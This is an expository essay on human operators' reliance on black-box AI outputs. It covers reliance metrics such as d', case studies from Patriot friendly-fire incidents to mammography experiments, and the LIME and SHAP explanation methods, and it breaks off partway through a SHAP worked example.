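# Black-box AI outputs and whether operators can be trained to understand them

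## What would it mean for an operator to understand a model's output?

A black-box model is a computer model that turns inputs into outputs in a way a person cannot follow. Doctors, pilots, air traffic controllers and soldiers increasingly act on the outputs of such models, and they often have to answer for the result when an output is wrong. Two common remedies are to attach an explanation to the output and to train the person who receives it. Both are meant to help that person understand the output, but understanding can mean several kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without the others.

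A model is a program that turns an input into an output, such as a label, a score, a recommendation or a page of text. In machine learning, the rule that connects the two is fitted to a large set of examples rather than written by a programmer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical hospital case, in which a tool analyses CT scans of the head for acute haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) and outputs highlighted suspect regions and a probability score. An operator is someone who acts on, supervises or can override a model's output while the model is in use, such as the emergency clinician who has to decide what to do for the patient.

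Gaube and colleagues distinguish that clinician from the overseer, such as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses. Both have to notice when the tool is wrong, so "operator" here covers both. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines an operator more narrowly, as a person with proper training to supervise the system and enough authority to override it. That definition requires training but doesn't specify what the training has to achieve.

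The term "black box" predates machine learning and, in classical cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, meant a system that observers can reach only from outside. They can turn the dials, watch the pointers and form hypotheses, as *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) puts it, but they cannot take the box apart. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), in which Cynthia Rudin argues for using interpretable models instead, separates two senses of the term. A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep learning models tend to be the first kind. Software that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending is an example of the second. Its documentation indicates that people could follow the calculation if they had access to it, a point that *Black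 Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes from Rudin. *How the machine thinks*, an article on spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, adds technical illiteracy as a third reason. In that case, a specialist could read the model but the person in front of it cannot.

A clinician cannot easily tell whether a model is hard to understand because it is secret, unfamiliar or too complex. Disclosure can solve the first problem and training the second, but neither lets a person trace a calculation that no human can follow. The developers of a complex model often cannot trace it either. According to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), they choose the broad architecture, such as a deep neural network or a decision tree, but have only limited influence on how the trained system solves the problem. They can inspect every component and still not know why the model gave a scan a score of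 0.83.

### Three kinds of understanding

An operator might understand how the model works in general. For the CT tool, this would include what sort of scans it was trained on, what the score stands for and which image features usually raise it. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) formalizes this kind of knowledge. Given a black-box predictor b and a dataset D, the task is to find a second predictor c that a person can comprehend and that mimics b over the whole range of inputs. This could be a small decision tree or a list of rules. Someone who has learned c has a working understanding of b, but that understanding is only as accurate as c's imitation of b.

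Understanding an output can also mean knowing why the model gave it. For a scan, that includes knowing which part raised the score and whether the score would have dropped if that part had looked normal. In this field, an explanation is information shown with an output that is meant to answer such questions. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what actually produced the output, and an explanation that is easy to read can still be unfaithful.

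The operator might also know where the model tends to be wrong. Suppose the CT tool often mistakes calcium deposits for blood and misses thin bleeds close to the bone. A clinician who knows this has a reason to recheck certain scans, even if she doesn't know what a neural network is.

An operator can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. An engineer who designed the tool may not know that it does badly on one particular hospital's scanner, while a radiographer who has watched it for a year may know that very well. The EDPS says that explanation tools can help users grasp how a system generally works without helping them see when it is ill-equipped for an unusual case, which is when oversight matters most. Knowing the reason for a single output helps an operator catch an error only if she can tell a good reason from a bad one. If the highlighting shows that a bright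 spot drove the score, the clinician still needs knowledge of radiology to judge whether the spot is blood or calcium.

According to Gaube and colleagues, the capacity to intervene depends on having the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the control to carry it out. On this reading, the operator's job is to recognise bad outputs, and reconstructing the computation matters only so far as it helps with that. Philosophers have defended a similar view about science. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports a view that testing can establish a black box's reliability without anyone understanding its inner workings, much as a doctor can prescribe a drug on the strength of trials without knowing how it acts.

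A track record describes the past, so relying on it entirely is a problem when a model's performance changes. Gaube and colleagues list model drift, the decline of a model's performance over time, among the risks that oversight is meant to catch. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its staff's list of the model's weak spots may no longer hold. An operator with some general knowledge of the model, such as that its training scans all came from older machines, can anticipate trouble before seeing any new errors. The strongest case for teaching operators how models work is therefore indirect. Such teaching might improve their guesses about where a model will fail, but experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

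### Names for the ways reliance goes wrong

The clinician makes a commission error when she follows a wrong recommendation, for example by starting treatment because the CT tool flagged a bleed that isn't there. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the system raised no alert, for example by sending a patient home when the scan shows a bleed that the tool didn't flag.

Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting an output that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) connects these terms to "misuse" and "disuse" in Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology of automation. It also notes that researchers often describe overreliance as errors of commission, which is a little too narrow for systems that raise alarms. If silence from the CT tool means "no bleed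 here", then a clinician who accepts that silence when there is a bleed has also overrelied. A study that scores only the flags will miss this kind of overreliance.

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the other available evidence warrants. The EDPS cites research in which people followed a system's recommendation even when it conflicted with their training or with other information they had. The bias does no visible harm while the model is right, so it can go unnoticed for a long time if the model is good. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible failures call for, and human-factors researchers have linked it to how operators divide their attention between tasks. A complacent clinician accepts a model's score without opening the scan, while one with automation bias opens the scan, sees evidence against the score,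 and follows the score anyway. Either error can harm the patient, but training that corrects one may not correct the other.

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adopts a definition that requires people both to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. An operator can recognise incorrect advice and still be unable to act on it. The EDPS describes advisers in Poland's public employment service who had formal authority to override a profiling algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them to do so, and understanding the algorithm better would not have improved those decisions.

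### From a two-by-two table to d'

With right and wrong outputs on one side, and acceptance and rejection on the other, every decision falls into one of four cells.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The operator rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

To fill in the table, researchers need cases whose true answer they know. Such cases are fairly easy to find for scans with a confirmed diagnosis, but much harder to find for text from large language models. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this text can be partly correct, or can concern matters of taste or personal life with no agreed standard of correctness. Researchers have therefore measured reliance mostly on tasks with clear-cut answers.

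Some common measures don't use the table. Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system, which measures an attitude. Raees and Papangelis argue that this doesn't show whether anyone relied on the right outputs. An operator may distrust a tool and still follow it because the queue is long, or may like a tool mainly because it agrees with her. The share of cases in which a person follows the model is no better, because it doesn't separate right outputs from wrong ones. Other tests show people an input and ask them to predict the model's output. A high score is evidence that someone has grasped the model's behaviour, but not that she would catch its errors. She can correctly predict that the tool will flag a scan without knowing whether the patient is bleeding. Conversely, a good radiologist may catch a false flag that she would never have predicted.

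A single cell of the table can mislead. An operator who rejects every output has an overreliance of zero, even if she can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. We also need to know how much more readily, if at all, she accepts right outputs than wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a standard framework for describing how well a detector picks out signals from noise, offers a way to measure this. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the framework to people who watch for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

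The idea is that each output leaves the operator with an impression of how sound it looks. Right outputs look sounder on average, but the impressions vary, so the two groups form two overlapping bell curves. In the simplest version of the theory the curves have the same width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is called d' ("d-prime"), as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out. The operator accepts whatever looks sounder than some threshold t. Put the peak for wrong outputs at 0 and the peak for right outputs at d'. The share of right outputs that she accepts is then the area of the upper curve beyond t, and likewise for the wrong ones. Write z for the function that turns a share back into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then z(share of right outputs accepted) equals d' − t,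 z(share of wrong outputs accepted) equals −t, and subtraction removes the threshold:

d' = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

If d' is 0, the operator has no discrimination, which here means the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. A separate measure, c, describes the operator's general readiness to accept outputs. It is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values, and it measures how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the two curves. c is negative for an operator who tends to accept outputs and positive for one who tends to reject them.

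When a share is exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which used d' to measure how well people told AI teammates from human ones, corrected for this by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. With this correction, an operator who accepted none of 20 wrong outputs gets a share of 0.5/21, or 2.4%.

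### A warning that lowers overreliance and leaves discrimination where it was

In an invented example, a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. An operator accepts 72 of its right outputs and 14 of its wrong ones. Her hospital then warns her that the model makes mistakes, and on 100 comparable cases she accepts 60 right outputs and 9 wrong ones. When she rejects an output, she works out the case herself, and on her own she is right 60% of the time.

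| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 72 (90%) | 60 (75%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 (overreliance) | 14 (70%) | 9 (45%) |
| Right outputs rejected, of 80 (underreliance) | 8 (10%) | 20 (25%) |
| d' | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| c | −0.90 | −0.27 |
| Joint accuracy | 80.4% | 78.6% |

Overreliance has fallen from 70% to 45%, but d' has barely changed. It was z(0.90) − z(0.70) = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 before the warning and z(0.75) − z(0.45) = 0.67 + 0.13 = 0.80 afterwards. The operator's threshold became stricter. At the new threshold, she would have accepted about 59 right outputs if her discrimination had stayed exactly the same, and she accepted 60. A study that reported only the fall in overreliance would make the warning look like a success. With only 20 wrong outputs, the difference in d' is meaningless anyway. If she had accepted 10 of them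 after the warning instead of 9, d' would have been 0.67, and with 8 it would have been 0.93.

Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. Before the warning, 72 come from right outputs that she accepted, and she gets 60% of the 14 rejected cases right by herself, which adds 8.4. After it, the sum is 60 plus 60% of 31, or 78.6. The model alone would have scored 80. So the pair had a tiny advantage over the model, and the warning turned it into a loss. (If the task had only two possible answers, so that rejecting a right output always meant choosing the wrong one, the drop would be steeper, from 78% to 71%.)

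The warning leads the operator to reject 12 more right outputs and 5 more wrong ones, so whether it helps depends on how well she decides those 17 cases herself. With these numbers, joint accuracy improves if she is right more than about 71% of the time. The warning could also be worthwhile if a wrong acceptance did far more damage than a wrong rejection, since joint accuracy weighs all errors alike. A hospital might sensibly want more caution for that reason, but reducing an operator's overreliance on the outputs doesn't mean she understands them better.

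Suppose instead that a training course had left her still accepting 72 right outputs but only 9 wrong ones. Overreliance would have fallen by just as much, from 70% to 45%, but d' would have risen to 1.41 and joint accuracy to 83.4%. This is the pattern to look for in any study of training, and it is visible only if the study reports how people treated right outputs as well as wrong ones.

A rise in d' doesn't show why the operator improved. She may have learned the model's weak spots, or she may just have become better at reading scans. Either would help her patients, but only the first is understanding of the model. To tell them apart, a study would also have to measure how well she reads scans without the model.

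### Agreement that isn't reliance

The two-by-two table also doesn't show whether the model contributed anything when an operator accepts a right output, since she may have already reached the same conclusion. Raees and Papangelis contrast the table with a newer approach in which people answer first, then see the model's output and can revise their answer. This approach gives two measures. Relative AI reliance is calculated from cases where the person was initially wrong and the model was right, and is the share in which she switched to the model's answer. Relative self-reliance is calculated from cases where the person was initially right and the model was wrong, and is the share in which she kept her own answer. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review used the first measure and nine used the second.

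The procedure is somewhat artificial, since many operators see the model's output before they have formed a view. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments recruited laypeople or crowd workers rather than operators. The terms are not standardized either, so two papers can use "overreliance" for different measures. One formula in the review is the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by the number of all cases of initial disagreement. In the invented example above, overreliance was the share of wrong outputs accepted.

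*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. It calculated d' and c with the formulas above but counted only cases where the person and the model initially disagreed, so its values are not comparable with those in the example. The models were right 77% of the time. When a model disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those two averages give a d' of roughly 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and leaned towards rejecting it.

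Correct disagreement made up 21% of all cases and incorrect disagreement 13%. This works out to people rejecting right advice in about 14% of all cases and giving up a right answer for wrong advice in under 3%. These figures leave out cases where the person and the model made the same mistake, and for some of the datasets Berger and colleagues had to infer people's first answers from a separate group that saw no advice. The result still counts against the assumption that the main danger is always too much acceptance.

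In Berger and colleagues' model, greater readiness to accept advice tends to improve decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse when the person is more accurate. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Participants were bad at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and also accepted too little advice overall. Berger and colleagues calculate that accepting more would by itself have improved their decisions. A warning about the AI's mistakes would probably have reduced both their overreliance and their accuracy.

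## What goes wrong when operators act on outputs they cannot check?

Berger and colleagues found that people rejected good advice more often than they gave in to bad advice, but some of the worst accidents with automated systems came from the second error. One of the most closely studied cases involves a weapon system that predates modern machine learning, so it helps show how much of the problem comes from black-box models and how much from the conditions in which people use them.

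### Patriot and AEGIS

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each shot, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, count a third friendly-fire incident, in which someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system.

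Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes both shootdowns in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In the first, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Such a missile would have been heading for the battery itself, so the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

After that, commanders wanted a second look before any further shot. They had crews put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered the crews to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare for a possible shot, and either did not know or did not remember that a ready launcher in automatic mode would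 fire. The interceptor's seeker had no missile to lock on to and locked on to the F-18 instead.

These are different mistakes. The first crew accepted a wrong output, which is overreliance. The director had a wrong output too, but he also misjudged what the system would do with his order. A lesson on the operating modes might have prevented that misjudgment.

The crews had some means of checking a classification. Kahn and colleagues report that operators identify a track by hand from its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer. The automatic mode uses the same evidence. After the war the Army began to teach crews how to query the system about its classifications, which suggests that earlier crews had lacked the habit of checking more than the means. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) add in *What is Wrong With Automation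 Bias?* that operators had noticed that some displays were incorrect but still followed the system's classification.

Army doctrine encouraged crews to act on the system's outputs. Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics of the training said that it consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified track. Requiring a person to approve each shot gave no protection when that person had learned to approve quickly. Their account fits the Tornado incident better than the F-18 one, since Hawley says the units that fired on the F-18 were in automatic mode.

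When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. The mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a system from the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, in cluttered airspace where a track is much easier to misidentify. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because those engagements were too fast for direct human control. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. The Army came away confident, made automatic operation normal, staffed Patriot with less experienced crews, and trained them less. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft.

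Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has a personal stake in this account. An Army board of inquiry was harsher on the tactical director, finding that he had enough evidence to abort the F-18 engagement after launch and recommending a reprimand. Hawley calls that hindsight bias because the crews in both incidents did what they had learned to do.

Kahn and colleagues contrast Patriot with AEGIS, a Navy system with very similar automatic functions. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track in an AEGIS engagement, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Navy training material reminds them that the equipment may be faulty and that they are responsible. Even so, in 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian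 aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The crew was fighting Iranian ships at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

The Patriot crews accepted wrong outputs, and the Vincennes crew rejected a right one, or at least failed to take it in. Kahn and colleagues present this as the result of opposite organisational biases, towards the system in the Patriot case and towards the human in the Navy. Their evidence for the Navy's bias is thin. The training manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had been taught. Its advice is to assume that a contact is an enemy if it doesn't answer the electronic query and time is short. That shows some distrust of the equipment but hardly any caution about firing. The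 crew may also have misread AEGIS under stress without having any particular distrust of it.

Ding (2024), in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces both accidents to much earlier decisions by procurement officials and contractors about how to develop the software. Ding argues that the Patriot computer malfunction arose because Army users and software contractors had too little contact, and that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. This may well be true of the malfunction, but a false track causes deaths only if a launcher fires at it, and in the F-18 case the launch depended on the operating mode and one officer's order. A 2005 Defense Science Board review, which Kahn and colleagues summarise, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including the displays, software and operating philosophy.

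### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Experiments can show how often people spot a wrong output, which accident reports can't do because investigators rarely hear about the errors that operators caught. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

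| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When a suggestion was right, a correct rating agreed with it, so the middle column also shows the share of right suggestions that readers accepted. The share of wrong suggestions they accepted can't be higher than the share of those cases they got wrong, which was 80.2% for the inexperienced group and 54.5% for the very experienced one. With these upper limits, d' was at least −0.02 for the inexperienced readers, 0.21 for the middle group and 0.81 for the very experienced, though these values are rough because they come from group averages. The inexperienced readers may therefore have been unable to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They rated about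 62% of the 40 cases correctly, whereas copying every suggestion would have scored 70%.

The very experienced readers accepted correct suggestions about as often as everyone else but resisted more of the wrong ones. Presumably this was because they were better at reading mammograms, since the AI was fake and there was no model to understand. Even so, they got more than half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong.

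The pretence also limits how far the results apply to real tools. The researchers chose where the suggestions would be wrong, and a real model's mistakes might be easier or harder to notice. It would also be unusual for a real tool to make ten correct suggestions in a row and then get 30% wrong. More importantly, the right and wrong suggestions were for different mammograms, so the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read to begin with. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points, but it could explain part of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, treats findings from simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing.

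A later pilot study from the University of Nottingham used a commercial AI product, according to AuntMinnie's news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers read cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with the AI. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. The difficulty of the cases does not easily explain this drop.

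On cases where the AI flagged something harmless, the same readers' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. So they weren't just following the flags. The tool attached a score to each suspicious region, and a low score may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, where the AI's highest score was 35%, six of the ten readers marked something as suspicious when unaided, but only two did with the AI. Another possibility is that readers became more reluctant to recall women in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together. That would reflect a stricter threshold for recall more than a reduced ability to tell cancers from healthy cases.

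Both experiments took place away from real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of clinical care with a milder but still serious result. According to the article, clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs.

### How attention moves away from a reliable aid

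After the Patriot shootdowns, the commanding general at the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of experiments on automated aids, offers an explanation of why this is so hard.

In their account, an operator has manual tasks to do while an automated aid handles another task. Whenever she checks the aid, it is right, so checking comes to seem like a poor use of her time and she shifts her attention to the manual tasks. When the aid eventually fails, she is probably looking elsewhere. If the failure has no visible consequences, she never learns of it and has no reason to start checking more.

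An operator who checks only a few outputs learns little from her checks. Suppose an aid makes one error in 200 outputs, and an operator who receives 40 outputs a day checks one in ten. On average, the aid makes an error every five working days, but she finds one only every 50. She can go weeks without finding an error, which makes it seem safe to check less.

A better model may make the remaining errors harder to catch. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when an automated aid was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tall tree, which does more damage than a short one when it falls. A more reliable aid is better overall only if its errors become rare enough to make up for the operator's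 reduced ability to catch them.

Parasuraman and Manzey report that experts as well as novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't prevent this. They also claim that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That claim is stronger and needs separate evidence.

Competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation. Dratsch's radiologists were only reading mammograms, and Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found automation bias in other single tasks, such as interpreting electrocardiograms. The Nottingham eye-tracking data also support this. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked unaided, and each fixation was about 0.02 seconds shorter. They looked at the images nearly as much as when unaided but found far fewer cancers. Failing to look at the images therefore doesn't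 explain the result, though attention could still play a part, since a person can look straight at a spot without taking it in.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tried to separate these effects by making an aid fail in two ways. Participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process-control task, some with the aid and some without. After being right for several trials in a row, the aid unexpectedly disappeared for one group and gave the other a wrong diagnosis.

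While the aid was right, it made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. When it disappeared, they took longer and their accuracy dropped somewhat, as one would expect from people who had stopped following the process closely. When it was wrong, accuracy dropped much more. Both groups had the same experience with the aid until it failed, so complacency built up beforehand can't easily explain the extra loss, which came from seeing a wrong answer.

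An operator can tell when an aid has disappeared, but a wrong diagnosis can look just like a right one. This matters for tools that raise alarms, such as software that reads CT scans. If the software crashes, the clinician will notice and read the scan herself, but she has no such reason to take over when it runs normally and misses a bleed. The missed cancers in the Nottingham study were errors of this second type.

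### How much of the blame belongs to opacity?

People can overrely on automation even when it involves no machine learning. Patriot identified tracks by a handful of documented criteria, so an engineer could work out why it had classified one as hostile. Its crews still misjudged it, although it was not a black box in the sense of being too complex to follow. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment with an even simpler system, an automated checklist for pilots. In a simulated engine fire, the checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. Three quarters of them did so, even though cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist.

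Opacity explains little about the first fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in the United States, in 2016, although the system uses machine learning to interpret camera images. Kahn and colleagues recount that Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, while the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. To avoid the trailer, he needed to look at the road, which required no knowledge of image recognition. A few weeks earlier, Tesla's president, who surely knew more about the system than most of its users, had written in an email after testing Autopilot that he got so absorbed in messages and calls that he drove past his exits.

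Sometimes the organisation leaves no time for checking. During the war in Gaza, the Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender to produce lists of potential targets, and there is evidence that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each before approving it. Others have called this automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts could not reasonably have verified the targets in the time they had, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use or deliberate misuse of the system. One could reply that a rushed analyst can also be biased, and that workload makes the bias worse. But the distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because an analyst with a few seconds per target can do very little with an explanation or a training course.

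There is also evidence that opacity does harm. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people were more complacent about highly reliable aids when they got no explanation of the aids' behaviour. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, reports that Dratsch has suggested teaching users how a system reasons and showing them the probability of each output, although his experiment tested neither. The clearest case is the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing added software called MCAS to help keep the plane stable and did not properly tell pilots about the change. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and US investigators found that the pilots had not responded to the software's unintended activation as Boeing had assumed they would. MCAS was opaque because Boeing communicated poorly, so the obvious remedies are better disclosure and training.

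Complexity and secrecy matter most when the operator has no other evidence to go on. A clinician who doubts a flagged CT scan can look at the scan, but when a model predicts that a patient will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) later in the day, there may be nothing comparable to look at yet. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A clinician can notice when an obviously ill patient gets a low score, but she can hardly tell from her own cases that the model ranks patients badly in general. The test shows that a weak model can go into routine use, and the researchers found the weakness only by comparing scores with outcomes.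 The test isn't evidence of overreliance, because it did not measure how often clinicians followed the scores.

The best field evidence, from ordinary breast screening, suggests that opacity by itself is not enough to cause harmful overreliance on a learned model. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women were detected in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and that the reading workload fell by 44%. If radiologists had been overlooking cancers because the AI hadn't flagged them, more cancers should have come to light between screening rounds, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be chance. The trial doesn't show that radiologists were good at catching the AI's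 errors, since the AI may have made few of them. In the Nottingham experiment, researchers had filled almost a quarter of the test set with cancers that the AI had missed, so readers met such errors far more often than a screening radiologist would.

Other evidence helps only an operator who can still interpret it, and long use of an aid may weaken that ability. Analysts of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot shut off and the crew stalled the plane, worried that automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying in difficult conditions. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors' unaided detection rate for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study was a single before-and-after comparison, so some other change may explain the drop. If the effect is real, a doctor who could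 check the model's outputs when the hospital bought it may be less able to do so a few years later.

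## How do explanation methods work, and what do they tell an operator?

A clinician with little other evidence about a patient might still be able to judge whether the model had a good reason for its score. Most explanation methods try to recover that reason after the model has given its output as usual. A separate procedure tests or inspects the model and produces something a person can read, called a post-hoc explanation. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which describe the model's behaviour as a whole. An operator in the middle of a case mostly needs a local explanation.

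### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. LIME fits a simple formula that imitates the model near that case. It only has to run the model on new inputs, so it works even if the owner keeps the code secret.

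Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and gives a 90% probability of flu. LIME makes thousands of copies of the notes with different words missing and runs the model on each. If the probability usually drops when "headache" is missing, that word pushed the prediction towards flu. LIME then fits a weighted sum of the words to all these results. Copies close to the original count more, and the sum may contain only a few words, so that someone can read it. In symbols, the explanation of an input x is

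ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black box and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. The function πₓ measures how close an altered copy is to x. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and the argmin is the g that makes the total smallest. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues used

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

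where z is an altered copy and z′ records which parts of the original it still contains. The target that g has to hit is the black box's own answer, f(z). The patient's true diagnosis appears nowhere in the calculation.

For an image, the parts are patches of similar pixels, which LIME greys out instead of deleting. In 2016, explaining one output of a large image network with LIME took about ten minutes. Hardware is faster now, but the network still has to process every altered copy before the clinician gets an explanation.

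In Ribeiro and colleagues' flu example, the doctor sees a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The list helps her understand why the model gave this output. She learns little from it about how the model works in general, because its weights apply only to this patient and similar ones, and headache might matter much less for the next patient.

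Sometimes the list also exposes a flaw in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the held-out test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. On ordinary web pages about religion, its accuracy was 57.3%. A person could spot this problem because she knew that headers have nothing to do with religion. In practice, that person is often a developer. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey in which organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting and did not show them to users.

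Explanation methods describe the model, not the disease. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) discusses a project that trained several neural networks to grade Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Each was more than 82% accurate, but the explanation method LIME marked partly different brain regions as important for each network. Hildt finds this counterintuitive, since medical knowledge would suggest much the same regions every time. LIME may have described some of the networks badly, or the networks may have relied on different regions, in which case the differing maps were correct. A neurologist who sees only one map can't tell which of these happened.

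### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) produces a list of features (items of the input, such as age or a test result) with a weight for each. It calculates the weights using the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

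Suppose a model gives a risk score of 10 when given no features, 30 when given only feature A, 20 when given only B, and 60 when given both. The amount of the rise from 10 to 60 that is due to A depends on which feature is added first, so the rule averages A's contribution over both orders.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B first, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
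| Average | 30 | 20 |

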